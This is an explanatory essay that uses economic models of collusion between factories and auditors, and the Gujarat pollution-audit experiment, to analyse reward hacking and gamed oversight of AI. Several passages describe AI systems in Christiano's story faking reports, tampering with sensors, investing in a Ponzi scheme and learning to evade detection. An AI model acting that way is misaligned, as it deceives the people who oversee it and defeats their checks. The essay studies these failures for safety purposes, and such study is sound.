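# Collusion between factories and their auditors as a model of gamed AI oversight, and the limits of patched reward functions

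## The factory, its auditor and the owner who cannot judge the work

An automated factory and the auditors who value its output can collude to produce an excellent quarterly report that matches no revenue. This defrauds the owner, who pays for an audit because they cannot judge the factory's work by looking at it. Businesses and regulators have long known this kind of fraud, and in the study of artificial intelligence it serves as a model of a wider problem. People train AI systems on measurements of the systems' work, and a system can earn a good measurement without doing good work, sometimes with the help of whoever takes the measurement.

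The case comes from Paul Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, a short speculative story from April 2021. Christiano is the former OpenAI researcher behind reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that trains AI models on people's ratings of their answers. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that he returned to the story's worry at a lecture in Toronto in November 2026, where he and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton warned that this kind of training gives a system an incentive to get a high score, which is different from teaching it to help.

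### Why the owner needs a report

Christiano's story begins with a boom in which machine learning systems run factories, warehouses, shipping and construction. Other systems design the factories and the robots inside them, and financial systems invest based on complicated forecasts and machine-generated audits. People can follow all this for a while. As the pace picks up, they can no longer train a system to produce factory designs that look good to them, because they do not know what the robots are doing or why. They cannot weigh the trade-offs between quality, robustness and cost. Arguments for an investment depend on claims about the whole economy over the next six months, which nobody can assess either.

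So people judge by results instead. They can see that a company pays its shareholders, that customers like the goods and that an account balance goes up.

One reader of the story doubted that technology would ever get so opaque. The reader argued that somebody understands each layer of today's enormously complex technology, and that even a very strange machine would come with reports of how well it performed for its price. Christiano accepted that the reports would exist and that knowing a machine by its reported results is a kind of understanding. But this kind frightened him, because people would know their machines only roughly as they know an ecosystem, while AI systems would understand those machines very well. This is a forecast, and the reader may turn out to be right about many industries, but there is a precedent in at least one narrow field. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues,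 2025) cites AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, which learned strategies that the world's best players could not follow.

### The parties and the score

Economists call the owner the principal, the party that wants the work done but cannot judge it directly. The factory, or the AI system that runs it, is the agent, which does the work. The auditor inspects the agent's work and reports to the principal. The agent and auditor collude when they act so that the report serves them and misleads the principal, which they can do without any explicit agreement. Christiano describes the factory's collusion in a single sentence and does not specify whether the auditors are people or machines, or what they gained. In economists' account of collusion, the pair's gain depends on how much the agent would lose from an honest report.

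The owner wants goods that customers will pay for but has only the audited figure, which is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the owner wants. Proxies are widespread in current AI training. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) lists some common ones: user ratings stand in for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence, and passing unit tests (small automatic checks on a program) for code that works.

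A proxy starts to shape an AI system's behaviour when developers build it into a reward function, the rule that scores what the system does during reinforcement learning. Training adjusts the system so that higher-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. If the factory's score is the value that the auditors put on its output, training strengthens whatever raises that value, whether that is making better goods or colluding with the auditors.

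A score can diverge from its purpose without anyone colluding or any model needing to mislead its makers. OpenAI once wanted to give its models more personality and built a reward model, which is a learned scoring rule, to encourage a "Nerdy" persona. According to the full report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the reward model happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, which its designers had not intended, and the models learned to mention them. OpenAI then used those answers to train further models, and several versions of ChatGPT ended up fixated on goblins and gremlins.

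Reward hacking is when a system gets a high score by exploiting the scoring rule instead of doing the intended task. According to NIST, the US standards agency, developers of leading language models have run into it as they have turned to reinforcement learning for complex work such as software development. Once someone notices the bad behaviour, developers can patch the reward function, or the measurements behind it, so that the behaviour is no longer rewarded. Farquhar and colleagues say developers currently deal with most reward hacking this way, but that it works only if whoever supplies the reward can detect the behaviour.

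### Judging work and judging results

The owner in the story has stopped judging the work and now judges results. *The spectrum* (2022), an essay by Ought, a research organisation that worked on AI for reasoning, explains the difference. Judging the work means asking whether each part of it is the right thing to do. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold correctly in space because they understood the plan and the modules, even though they had no record of earlier telescopes of the same kind. Judging results means looking at how things came out and favouring whatever led to good outcomes.

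Ought applies the distinction to an AI system that advises a business on trades, product launches and hiring. Developers could train it on business returns, so that it learns to recommend actions that look good in hindsight. Or they could train it to recommend actions that look good to a human supervisor in foresight, and give the supervisor AI tools to examine each proposal before anyone acts on it. They could also combine the two. For example, a supervisor might pick several sensible proposals and leave the final choice to a system that predicts returns.

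The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the two approaches in symbols. An outcome reward for an answer y to a task x is

R(x, y) = 1 if Verifier(x, y) = correct, and 0 otherwise.

A process reward adds up scores for the individual steps, r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T, where each score depends on the task and the reasoning up to that step. In the factory, x is the owner's order, y is the quarter's output and the verifier is the auditor. The first formula includes the auditor's verdict but not the output's true value. This hardly matters for an arithmetic problem with a known answer, because the verdict and the truth almost always agree, but in a factory that nobody understands they can differ by as much as the auditor can hide.

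Judging results still has considerable advantages. The textbook describes outcome rewards as easy to collect and scale wherever a verifier exists, whereas step-by-step feedback is harder to collect and easier to hack if its designers specify it badly. People who judge the work can also reject something brilliant. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game of its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol baffled top players and looked like a blunder. They saw how good it was only after the game. A supervisor who scored moves before the outcome was known would have marked it down, but training on wins and losses got it right.

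The rules of Go settle who has won, and no move can falsify the result. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a move people don't understand can still be known to be good in Go, because the reward is perfectly specified. Where the reward may be wrong, an incomprehensible strategy could be a discovery or could exploit the error, and people cannot count on being able to tell which. Ought describes the same difficulty as a failure to separate "things seem good" from "things are good". The factory's owner is in this position, with a score that somebody can fake and no independent way to judge the work.

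Ought recommends judging the work wherever possible, but concedes that developers have an incentive not to. A developer can nearly always do better on any single measure by training the whole system on that measure than by keeping each part understandable. Owners who compete with one another will feel this incentive. In Christiano's story they have little choice anyway, because judging the work requires someone who understands it.

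### Two more frauds

The factory is one of three early failures in the story. In another, an AI financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with later investors' deposits. The account looks healthy until the client tries to withdraw. Regulators eventually shut the fund down, but people with bad AI advisers still lose money. In the third, a war game, drones meant to defend a city let the enemy take it on condition that they can corrupt the communications coming out, so that everything appears to be fine. This is sensor tampering, which changes what a measuring device reports without improving what it measures.

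Another reader complained that stories like this depend on an AI too stupid to tell a measurement from the thing measured. Christiano answered that the systems in his story understand the difference clearly. That reading is better and more troubling. An adviser that mistook a Ponzi scheme for a sound investment would need better information. The adviser in the story could predict that its client would be furious on finding out months later. It invested anyway, because its training rewards depended on the account balance, not on what happened afterwards.

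### The repairs

The people in the story first try to fix scores that come too early by keeping them open for longer. They no longer train AI financial advisers solely to increase an account balance. An adviser also receives a large negative reward if the gains later turn out to be fraudulent. By now there are enough examples of fraud for the systems to grasp the idea, and they learn to choose actions that nobody will eventually recognise as fraud.

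The factory gets a similar patch. When someone later corrects an audit, the corrected figures replace the original ones in the factory's score, with a large penalty added. For the drones, commanders stop relying only on messages from the city and add satellites and other indicators. All three patches replace a quick reading with a score based on how the outcome looks to people later, after audits and corrections. The systems learn to treat the early figures as a clue to that later judgment, and they aim partly to keep anything from looking suspicious the next year.

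People then make the later judgment harder to fool. They audit the auditors. They use machine learning to predict the readings of many sensors, so that a reading out of line with the rest attracts attention. If someone threatens an auditor, the cameras in the auditor's office or the auditor's email records will show it. If someone corrupts the link to one camera, a hundred others cover the same scene.

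A calculation with invented figures shows how these repairs depend on one another. Suppose honest work earns the factory a score of 60 and a fraudulent report earns 100. If the fraud comes to light, the corrected figure is 0, since there was no revenue, and the reward function also subtracts a penalty P. With a probability q of discovery, fraud then earns on average

100(1 − q) − qP.

With P at zero, corrected figures alone make honest work score better once the chance of discovery, q, passes 40%. At a 10% chance the penalty has to exceed 300, and at 1% it has to exceed 3,900. Corrections and penalties increase the loss from being discovered, while audits of auditors and additional cameras make discovery more likely. Strengthening one can compensate for weakness in the other, but only up to a point, because no penalty has any effect if q is zero.

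### How seriously Christiano meant it

Christiano called the story "pretty informal" and described it as the latest in a long series of attempts that he expected to keep improving. An earlier attempt, *What failure looks like*, warned that machine learning would make people better at getting what they can measure, which could cause slow, cumulative harm. In the 2021 story, the technical problem is somewhat harder than in his central forecast, society handles AI more competently, and the outcome is worse. He placed the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each count, meaning roughly a 10 to 20% chance that the world would turn out at least that far from his expectations.

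Researchers often separate the choice of a goal for an AI system (outer alignment) from the question of whether the trained system really pursues that goal (inner alignment). The title says "outer" because Christiano assumed that inner alignment succeeds. His factories and advisers pursue good-looking results, as they were trained to, and have no hidden aims. He considered this one of the least realistic parts of the story, and thought that systems with other aims would usually cause trouble sooner. But the assumption makes the case easier to study, because any remaining failure must come from the score and from the people and machines that supply it.

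In the November 2026 interview *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) summarises Christiano's view that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will still help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

In the story, too, the patches work for a good while. Everyone knows that a carelessly trained system will mislead its owner to get a good score, so nobody deploys one any more, and the factory's reports match its revenue again. But every repair relies on somebody eventually finding out what the factory really produced. The owner hired an auditor because that was already too hard to see, and the story ends in catastrophe once the checks have become as incomprehensible as the factories. It is unclear how far penalties, second auditors, more sensors and corrected rewards can keep a report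 honest when its reader has no other way of knowing what was produced.

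## Why an agent and an auditor gain by colluding

The standard economic model of this fraud has three levels: an owner, an auditor and a factory. It comes from Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985). Earlier economists had mostly treated a hierarchy as a chain of separate relationships, in which the owner manages the auditor and the auditor watches the factory. Tirole pointed out that when there are three parties, any two can make a deal at the expense of the third. His examples include a colonel who covers for his regiment when reporting to the generals, and a PhD adviser who oversells a student to employers.

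### The worker, the engineer and the owner

In Tirole's example, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty, and the owner sees only that the parts arrive. The owner cannot pay by true quality, because faults may take a long time to appear and the worker would have to trust an owner who could withhold pay by claiming not to know the quality yet. So the owner hires a production engineer, who takes a sample of fixed size, counts the faulty parts and reports a number. The engineer can report fewer faulty parts than the sample contained, but not more, because the worker could demand to see the extra ones.

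Suppose the owner can see every payment between the worker and the engineer. The owner then pays the engineer a fixed salary and cuts the worker's pay for each fault the engineer reports. The engineer gains nothing by lying. To reward honesty, Tirole adds a tiny bonus for each reported fault, which is safe because the engineer cannot invent faults. The fixed salary also saves the owner money, because the engineer dislikes risk and will accept a lower wage if it is certain. The owner learns as much as they would by sampling the parts in person, and the worker has a reason to take care.

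Now suppose the worker can pay the engineer in secret. If five reported faults would cost the worker 10 in pay, and the engineer earns the same salary for reporting none, any payment below 10 leaves both better off. Economists call this a side payment, which is anything of value the agent gives the auditor without the principal's knowledge.

Paying the engineer properly for reporting faults also fails in this example. The worker and the engineer can share money freely, so they care about their total pay and not about which of them receives it. The engineer can always report fewer faults than the sample contains, so a worse sample gives the pair more reports to choose from, and careless work never lowers the most they can collect. The engineer reports no faults if the owner pays well for clean reports, and the worker supplies faults if the owner pays well for reporting them. Under every pay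 scheme, the pair do best when the worker makes no effort. The engineer is then "completely useless", in Tirole's words, and the owner would do better to hire nobody. The owner could get all the engineer's information for one salary if payments between the pair were visible, but can't get it at any price when they are hidden.

Tirole presents this as an extreme case. It assumes that side payments lose no value in transfer and that the owner has no other source of information about quality. If either assumption fails, the auditor has some value to the owner.

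### What a truthful report costs

A side payment usually costs the payer more than it is worth to the recipient. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) studies regulators who serve the firms they regulate, and gives several reasons for this loss. A bribe exposes both sides to prosecution. An official would rather have the cash value of an expensive dinner than the dinner. Favouring a firm may also go against the official's own sense of public service.

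Tirole built this loss into a later version of his model, which *Monitoring and Collusion with “Soft” Information* (Baliga, 1999) restates. Suppose a factory can fill an order at a cost of either 40 or 50, and only the factory knows which. An owner who needs the goods in either case has to offer 50, so a low-cost factory keeps an extra 10. If an auditor proves that the cost was 40, the owner pays only 40. The low-cost factory's stake, meaning what it would lose from a truthful report, is therefore 10, and it will pay up to that amount for a false one.

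If only a fraction k of each side payment reaches the auditor, the factory can make silence worth at most 10k to the auditor. The owner therefore has to offer the auditor at least 10k for proof of the low cost. At k = 0.6, the owner pays 6 and keeps 4 of the 10 that the proof saves. At k = 1, the owner pays the full 10 and gains nothing from having an auditor.

The owner saves this money only when there is something to find and the auditor finds it. The average saving per order is

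(chance of a low-cost factory) × (chance that the auditor finds proof) × 10(1 − k).

If half of all factories have low costs and the auditor finds proof at 40% of those factories, the owner saves 0.8 per order at k = 0.6, compared with 2 if nobody could bribe the auditor.

This calculation assumes that the auditor would otherwise work for nothing. Most auditors earn a salary, and the owner could pay part of it as rewards. With these figures the reward averages 1.2 per order, so an auditor who was indifferent to risk and signed up before the inspection would accept a salary lower by that amount. The owner would then pay nothing extra for honesty. *Incentives in Hierarchies* (Mookherjee, 2009), a survey of this literature, explains that in Tirole's published model the owner loses nothing if the auditor is indifferent to risk. The more the auditor dislikes risk, the more the owner has to pay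 them to accept a salary that depends on what the inspection finds.

The owner can also pay the factory less for good results. The factory then has less to gain from a false report, so a smaller reward keeps the auditor honest, but the factory also has less reason to do good work. Laffont and Tirole reach the same conclusion about regulation, where the danger that a firm will win over its regulator leads the government to give the firm weaker incentives to cut costs. They suggest that observed collusion is only the "tip of the iceberg", and that the larger part consists of the rules and weak incentives organisations adopt to prevent it. An owner who expects collusion can also cut both parties' official pay in advance, so the factory and auditor may end up no richer for being able to collude, while the owner still gets worse work.

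### Why side payments are mostly not money

A factory with a stake in the audit's result has a reason to pay the auditor, but collusion also requires a means of payment and some assurance that both will keep the deal.

Cash leaves evidence, so Tirole expects most side payments to take other forms. He draws on the French sociologist Michel Crozier's studies of a public accounting agency and the state tobacco monopoly. Crozier found that foremen usually sided with their workers and told their superiors little about the shop floor. In return, the foremen got a calmer workplace, and workers blamed difficulties on people higher up. Laffont and Tirole add that a regulated firm can spare an agency public criticism, or support politicians who have influence over the agency. None of these favours is obviously useful to an AI auditor, which would need some other reason to collude.

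Future jobs are especially hard to police as rewards for collusion. A defence contractor that hires the official who used to oversee its work can say that it wanted the official's talent, which may be true. The government, which is the owner in this case, can see the hiring but can't prove that it was a reward. Laffont and Tirole quote J. Ronald Fox, a former US assistant secretary of defense, who warned that an officer who controlled contractors too firmly might damage his chances of a second career.

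An auditor can also gain from collusion by saving effort. In *A theory of soft capture*, Agrell and Gautier (2010) consider a regulator who has to spend resources to measure a characteristic of a firm, such as its efficiency. The firm offers a less accurate measurement for free, and the regulator passes it on, without either party having to propose anything improper.

### What makes the deal stick

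No court will enforce an agreement to falsify an audit. The factory could refuse to pay once the report is in, and the auditor could take the payment and report the truth anyway. Tirole's main explanation for why such agreements hold is that two people who expect to deal with each other for years both have something to lose by cheating. In shorter relationships, honour, social custom and reluctance to hurt someone face to face can also discourage cheating to some extent.

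The auditor may also have a long relationship with the owner, but Tirole explains why it usually matters less than the one with the factory. The factory knows roughly what the auditor must have seen, so it can tell at once whether the auditor kept the bargain. The owner cannot tell an honest clean report from a false one, and would need a very long record to judge the auditor's loyalty.

Tirole therefore argues that long relationships can also make collusion easier, whereas a common view among economists of the time was that they improve information and discourage opportunism. He thinks this helps to explain why organisations move supervisors between posts and hire consultants, who are expensive and know less about the firm but have few old favours to return. The German federal government rotates staff as a precaution against corruption, and Abbink's *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption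 policy* tested the idea in a laboratory. Some potential bribers and officials kept the same partner throughout, while others changed partners every round. Changing partners significantly reduced the size of bribes and the number of bad decisions they caused.

Short, Toffel and Hugill, in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers and found that auditors reported fewer violations at factories they had audited before. They also reported fewer when the supplier paid for the audit. Tirole's model would predict both results, but they do not prove collusion, because a factory may fix what an auditor found the first time, or a returning auditor may look less carefully.

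Repeated dealings can also change k. In *The Life Cycle of Regulatory Agencies*, Martimort (1999) models a firm that gains influence through repeated dealings with its regulator, and uses those dealings to explain the cost of side payments. If an owner sets the auditor's reward for k = 0.6, it may be too small some years later, when the agent and auditor trust each other more.

Rotating auditors does not always prevent collusion, because a long-lived firm can build a reputation with auditors it has never met. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, model a firm that faces a new inspector in every period. Later inspectors learn nothing from a bribe, which has to stay secret, but they can see whom the firm hires. If it hires lenient inspectors, their successors can expect the same reward for leniency without any explicit agreement. De Chiara and Schwarz propose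 banning such jobs only for inspectors who reported no evidence against the firm.

Tabakovic and Wollmann found in 2018 that US patent examiners granted more patents to the law firms that later hired them. Other inventors cited those patents less, which suggests that the examiners had applied a lower standard. The difference shrank when the chance of being hired fell for outside reasons, such as a recession. But the prospect of a job can also make an official work harder, because a future employer may want proof of skill more than a favour. DeHaan and colleagues found in 2015 that lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission who later joined law firms had, if anything, enforced the rules more aggressively, although those who stayed in Washington tended to be laxer.

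### Hiding evidence and shading an opinion

The reward of 6 in the earlier example works only if the auditor has to prove that the factory's cost was low. Baliga calls this kind of evidence hard, meaning that an auditor can hide it but cannot invent it, because others can verify it. Examples are a faulty part or a genuine invoice. Mookherjee adds that when hard evidence excuses the factory, for example by proving that conditions were bad, the auditor and the factory both want the owner to see it. Even a corrupt auditor will pass it on, and one who charges little may be worth hiring for this alone.

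Many audit findings are closer to opinions, such as an estimate of what an order should have cost. Baliga calls these findings soft. If the owner offers a reward of 6 for an opinion that the cost was low, an auditor who found nothing can still give that opinion, so the reward that stops auditors from hiding findings also encourages them to make findings up.

Figures that look objective can also be soft. Baliga cites Melville Dalton's 1959 study of an industrial plant where the solution in a series of vats was about three times its ideal strength, some ten degrees too warm, and flowing at twice the expected rate. The plant's chemists sampled it regularly, but their analyses showed that everything met the laboratory's ideal.

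Baliga's solution relies on the factory knowing what the auditor found. The owner asks each of them separately whether the auditor discovered a low cost. If their answers differ, the owner pays neither. If both say yes, the factory gets 40 and the auditor 6. If both say no, the factory gets 50 and the auditor nothing. An auditor who invents a finding gains nothing unless the factory confirms it, and confirming it would cost the factory 10. Agreeing to hide a real finding would earn the factory 10, but at k = 0.6 the factory would have to spend all of it to deliver the 6 that the auditor gives up. Baliga concludes that opinions can serve the owner as well as hard evidence, and at the same cost, as long as side payments lose value when transferred.

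The proof shows that if both parties answer honestly, neither gains by changing its answer. But the same is true if both always answer no. An auditor who expects the factory to answer no gets nothing for answering yes, because the answers will differ. The factory also prefers this outcome. The two can settle into it without a side payment or a conversation, and the owner then pays 50 for every order.

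### Being paid not to look

An auditor can also collude before finding anything to report. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes an agreement to misreport what an inspection found from a payment to stop inspecting. The second kind is harder to detect afterwards, because the auditor has no findings to suppress and an empty report looks the same whether the auditor searched hard or not at all.

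The earlier example shows why it can also cost more to prevent. Suppose an inspection costs the auditor c in effort and has a chance p of proving that a low-cost factory's costs are low. The factory expects to lose 10p if the auditor looks, so it can make looking away worth up to 10kp, and the auditor saves c as well. A reward R for proof makes inspecting worthwhile only if pR − c is at least 10kp, which means that

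R ≥ 10k + c/p.

With k = 0.6, an effort cost of 1 and a 50% chance of finding proof, the reward has to rise from 6 to 8. At a 10% chance it has to reach 16, more than the 10 the owner would recover. When inspection costs little and usually succeeds, the reward barely has to rise. Bac and Kucuksenel likewise find that the owner can ignore payments for not looking if inspection is likely to produce information at low cost, but otherwise has to widen the gap between what the auditor earns for evidence and for an empty report.

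### When the owner has another source

The engineer in Tirole's example became useless partly because the owner knew only that the parts had arrived. Tirole makes an exception for an owner who can observe some outcome that depends on true quality. If customers tend to return more parts when more are faulty, for example, the owner can cut the engineer's pay when returns rise. A clean report on a bad batch will then cost the engineer money later, so the worker has to offer more to get one. The engineer may do better by starting to "put the screws on", as Tirole puts it, and making the worker take care.

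Returns do not have to measure quality exactly, but the less closely they track it, the more an honest engineer's pay depends on luck. In the extreme case, the owner takes a fixed sum and the engineer keeps whatever else the parts earn. The engineer then bears the cost of every fault and has no reason to deceive the owner. This works only if the outcome captures everything the owner's income depends on and the engineer is indifferent to risk. Few auditors could absorb a factory's losses, so an owner can pass on only part of the risk, and some room for collusion remains.

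Revenue is an outcome of this kind in Christiano's story, where the quarterly report was excellent but no revenue matched it. Tying the auditors' fees to revenue would give them a reason to value the output honestly, as long as neither the factory nor the auditors supply the revenue figures. Sensors could serve the same purpose if neither party can tamper with them.

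## Field evidence from factory audits in Gujarat

A factory can sell its goods however much it pollutes, so a regulator cannot check a pollution audit against revenue and needs someone to measure the waste. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who did this. In 2009 four economists and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, began a two-year experiment to find out whether auditors would report more truthfully if they no longer depended on the factories. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the results. In this case the board is the principal, the factories are the agents, and the auditors are private firms.

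### A market for lenient audits

Gujarat's factory audits began after farmers sued the state government in 1995 for failing to stop factories from dumping waste into an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from a non-profit that supported the experiment. The Gujarat High Court then required plants with a high potential to pollute to file an audit every year. An auditor spent about a day at the plant in each of three seasons, sampled its waste water and chimney gas, and sent the readings to the plant and the state pollution control board. The board was responsible for about 20,000 plants and had too few staff to inspect them all.

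The rules required audit teams to renew their certification every two years and barred any firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. The board could decertify an auditor who filed inaccurate reports and void that auditor's other reports. But a plant that had to change auditors still picked the next one, so a reputation for leniency could win an auditor new clients.

Auditors and plants told Duflo and colleagues that an audit report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or about $200 to $300. Plants that disclosed what they had paid gave an average of about 24,000 rupees. But taking and analysing all the readings at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. The researchers concluded from these prices that auditors often skipped some of the measurements and based their figures on something else.

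The plants had a stake in those figures. In the year before the experiment, the board had cited about a quarter of the plants in the study for violations and ordered the power or water cut off at about 10%. The ordinary fee, and the prospect of earning it again the next year, could reward an auditor for a clean report, so a plant did not need a secret side payment to avoid this kind of action.

Everyone involved thought the system worked badly. The board considered the reports too inaccurate to use for enforcement and barely reviewed them. Industry then asked the court to abolish the audits, arguing that the board never followed them up, but the court refused.

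### Changing who chose, paid and checked the auditor

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to new rules and left the other 240 under the old system as a control group.

The researchers randomly assigned auditors to the treated plants, which had to accept them. The auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, nearly twice the usual price, from a central pool that the researchers had funded by raising money. The researchers estimated that proper measurement added about 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs, more than the 21,000 that the new fee added to the average auditor's income.

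Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These back-checks measured the same pollutants at the same places in the plant. Auditors knew the odds of a back-check, but the visits were unannounced.

In the first year an inaccurate auditor faced no set penalty. In the second, pay depended on accuracy. For each pollutant, the researchers calculated

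d = (auditor's reading − back-check reading) ÷ standard deviation of back-check readings,

where the standard deviation measures how widely readings of that pollutant vary. They averaged d over the water pollutants and separately over the air pollutants, and then took the average of those two figures. A score of zero meant that the auditor's readings matched the back-checks on average, and a negative score meant that the auditor had reported too little pollution. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

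This score is itself a proxy, and its formula lets an auditor offset an understatement of one pollutant by overstating another. Still, meeting it was harder than pleasing a plant manager who wanted a clean report, and an auditor who invented figures could not know what the colleges would measure.

The researchers also needed to know how truthful auditors were under the old system, so near the end of the second year they sent the same colleges to a sample of control plants without warning the auditors. They did not share these results with the board or use them to set anyone's pay.

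### Readings just under the limit

The control group's reports were badly wrong. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. Back-checks found that only 56% of readings were within it.

The pattern was clearest for suspended particles, an air pollutant with a limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported readings between 75% and 100% of that limit at 73% of control plants, and readings above it at 7%. The back-checks found 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit.

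The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, but the back-checks did not. Both would have clustered there if the cause were innocent, such as plants spending just enough on cleaning their waste to comply, or the government setting the limit at a level most plants already met. The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. This suggests that some auditors had not measured at all, since an auditor who wanted only to flatter a client would have no reason to hide an excellent result. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a figure just inside the limit cost less than documenting a very low one.

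Under the new rules, the share of readings that falsely showed compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, to roughly 5%. Auditors understated pollution at control plants by an average of 0.30 standard deviations, and the new rules removed nearly 70% of that gap. Some false reporting continued, as auditors placed 39% of treated plants in the narrow band below the particle limit, while back-checks placed 14% there.

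### The same firms told the truth at some plants and not at others

One possible explanation is that honest audit firms were keener to join the experiment, which would have made reports on treated plants more truthful without any firm changing its behaviour.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, which let the researchers test whether differences between firms explained the result. Nine firms did so in the first year, and 15 of the 34 then at work did so in the second. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports across the two groups of plants, readings at treated plants were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance. The figure for all firms together was 15 points, so differences between firms could not account for the result. Each firm had the same management and scruples in both groups, but the groups differed in who chose the firm, who paid it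 and whether anyone might repeat its measurements.

The comparison also counts against the idea that better pay makes auditors more careful in general, since a better-paid firm could have used the extra money to do careful work at every plant it audited.

The evidence is weaker when each firm's readings are compared directly with back-checks. In the smaller sample that had both, the researchers estimated an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations. Chance alone would produce a result that large about 12% of the time, which is above the usual threshold for statistical significance. The estimate is still close to the one for all firms.

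In the supply-chain audits that Short and colleagues analysed, suppliers that paid for their own audits may have differed in other ways from those that didn't. The Gujarat experiment assigned plants to groups at random, so it is much better evidence that the way auditors are hired and paid affects what they report.

### The dirtiest plants cleaned up

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured pollution at plants in both groups. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the treated plants. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the economics research network J-PAL, reports this difference as a 28% cut in emissions. Most of the improvement was in water pollution. The change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

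With more accurate audits, the share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The reductions in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, which could cut a lot and still exceed the limit. For example, the limit for one standard measure of organic waste in water was 30 milligrams per litre, but back-check readings averaged 191 at plants that discharged without further treatment.

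The board's enforcement pattern explains why these plants responded. When its inspectors found a reading less than 1.5 times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10% of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70%. Accurate audit reports changed the behaviour of the agent (the plant) only where the principal (the board) was prepared to act on them. The worst polluters had the most to lose from accurate reporting, while a plant slightly over the limit could still expect only a letter.

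The size of the reduction in pollution is less certain than the improvement in reporting. A few control plants with very high readings account for part of the reduction, and capping the top 1% of readings lowers it to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue against capping them because those plants had long records of violations and other samples from the same sites were also far above average. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, but the benefit figure depends on uncertain estimates of the harm from pollution.

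### Why the result belongs to the whole package

The treated plants received all parts of the reform at once, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. The researchers had too few plants to test the parts separately and expected some parts to fail on their own. Without back-checks, an auditor could pocket a higher fee, or share it with the plant, and go on inventing readings. Back-checks would do less if plants still chose their auditors, because lenient auditors would still win business. Random assignment would not help much if the fee were too low to pay for the measurements.

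The accuracy bonus started a year after the rest of the treatment, which provides some evidence of its separate effect. The pollution that auditors reported at treated plants fell through the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. The control group had no similar jump. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more truthful, although something else could have changed at treated plants at the same time.

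Roughly 30% of the plants filed no audit in a typical year, and some of the dirtiest may have preferred to risk a penalty rather than file. Changing the auditors' incentives did not noticeably increase the number of reports filed.

The back-checks depended on engineering colleges that could measure the pollution independently, using the same equipment and procedures as the auditors at the same chimneys. Pollution varies from day to day, so one mismatch proved little, but an auditor whose readings were lower than the back-checks across many pollutants and plants was probably underreporting deliberately. The Gujarat results support changing how auditors are paid and checked where independent measurement is possible, but they give little guidance for cases like Christiano's story, where nobody can take a second reading.

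Even in Gujarat, the arrangement might weaken over time. The experiment lasted two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the back-checkers could eventually begin to collude with the auditors.

### What Gujarat kept

The board's leaders approved a permanent reform in 2012, with random assignment of auditors, fixed fees and rechecks by academic auditors. The High Court had created the audits, so it also had to approve the changes, which it did only in 2015. According to J-PAL, software has assigned auditors to plants at random across the state since March of that year, so neither the auditors nor the board's officials decide who audits whom. Plants pay a fixed fee for the audit.

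3ie found that the board had still not introduced the rechecks in 2019. Its officials read through the audit reports, but nobody returned to the plants to repeat the measurements. A former official said that the board had adopted only the "practicable" suggestions and left the rest for later. Officials gave no reason, but 3ie suggests that the board may have lacked money or staff, or that existing auditors had influence. Without rechecks, the board also had no basis for an accuracy bonus.

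Gujarat kept the parts that stop a plant from choosing a lenient auditor but dropped the part that would catch an auditor who invents figures. An assigned auditor on a fixed fee can still save money by not measuring, or accept a side payment. The 80% fall in false reports came from all the parts together, so it is not evidence that the present system has the same effect.

Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, held consultations on the scheme but changed nothing. India's environment ministry issued national Environment Audit Rules in August 2025. According to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*, the rules assign auditors at random and bar those with ties to the project. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that the system also needs repeat audits by regulators and pooled fees so that companies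 do not pay their auditors directly.

### AI developers will choose their own auditors in Illinois

Illinois has had to make the same choices for audits of AI companies. In July 2026 it became the first US state to require independent audits of large developers of frontier models, the most computationally demanding AI systems. The audits begin in 2028 and apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Similar laws in California and New York contain no such requirement, according to a summary by the law firm Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

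Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer chooses the auditor and may pay for the audit. The Act says that a large developer "shall annually retain a third party", which must have expertise in frontier model safety. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result.

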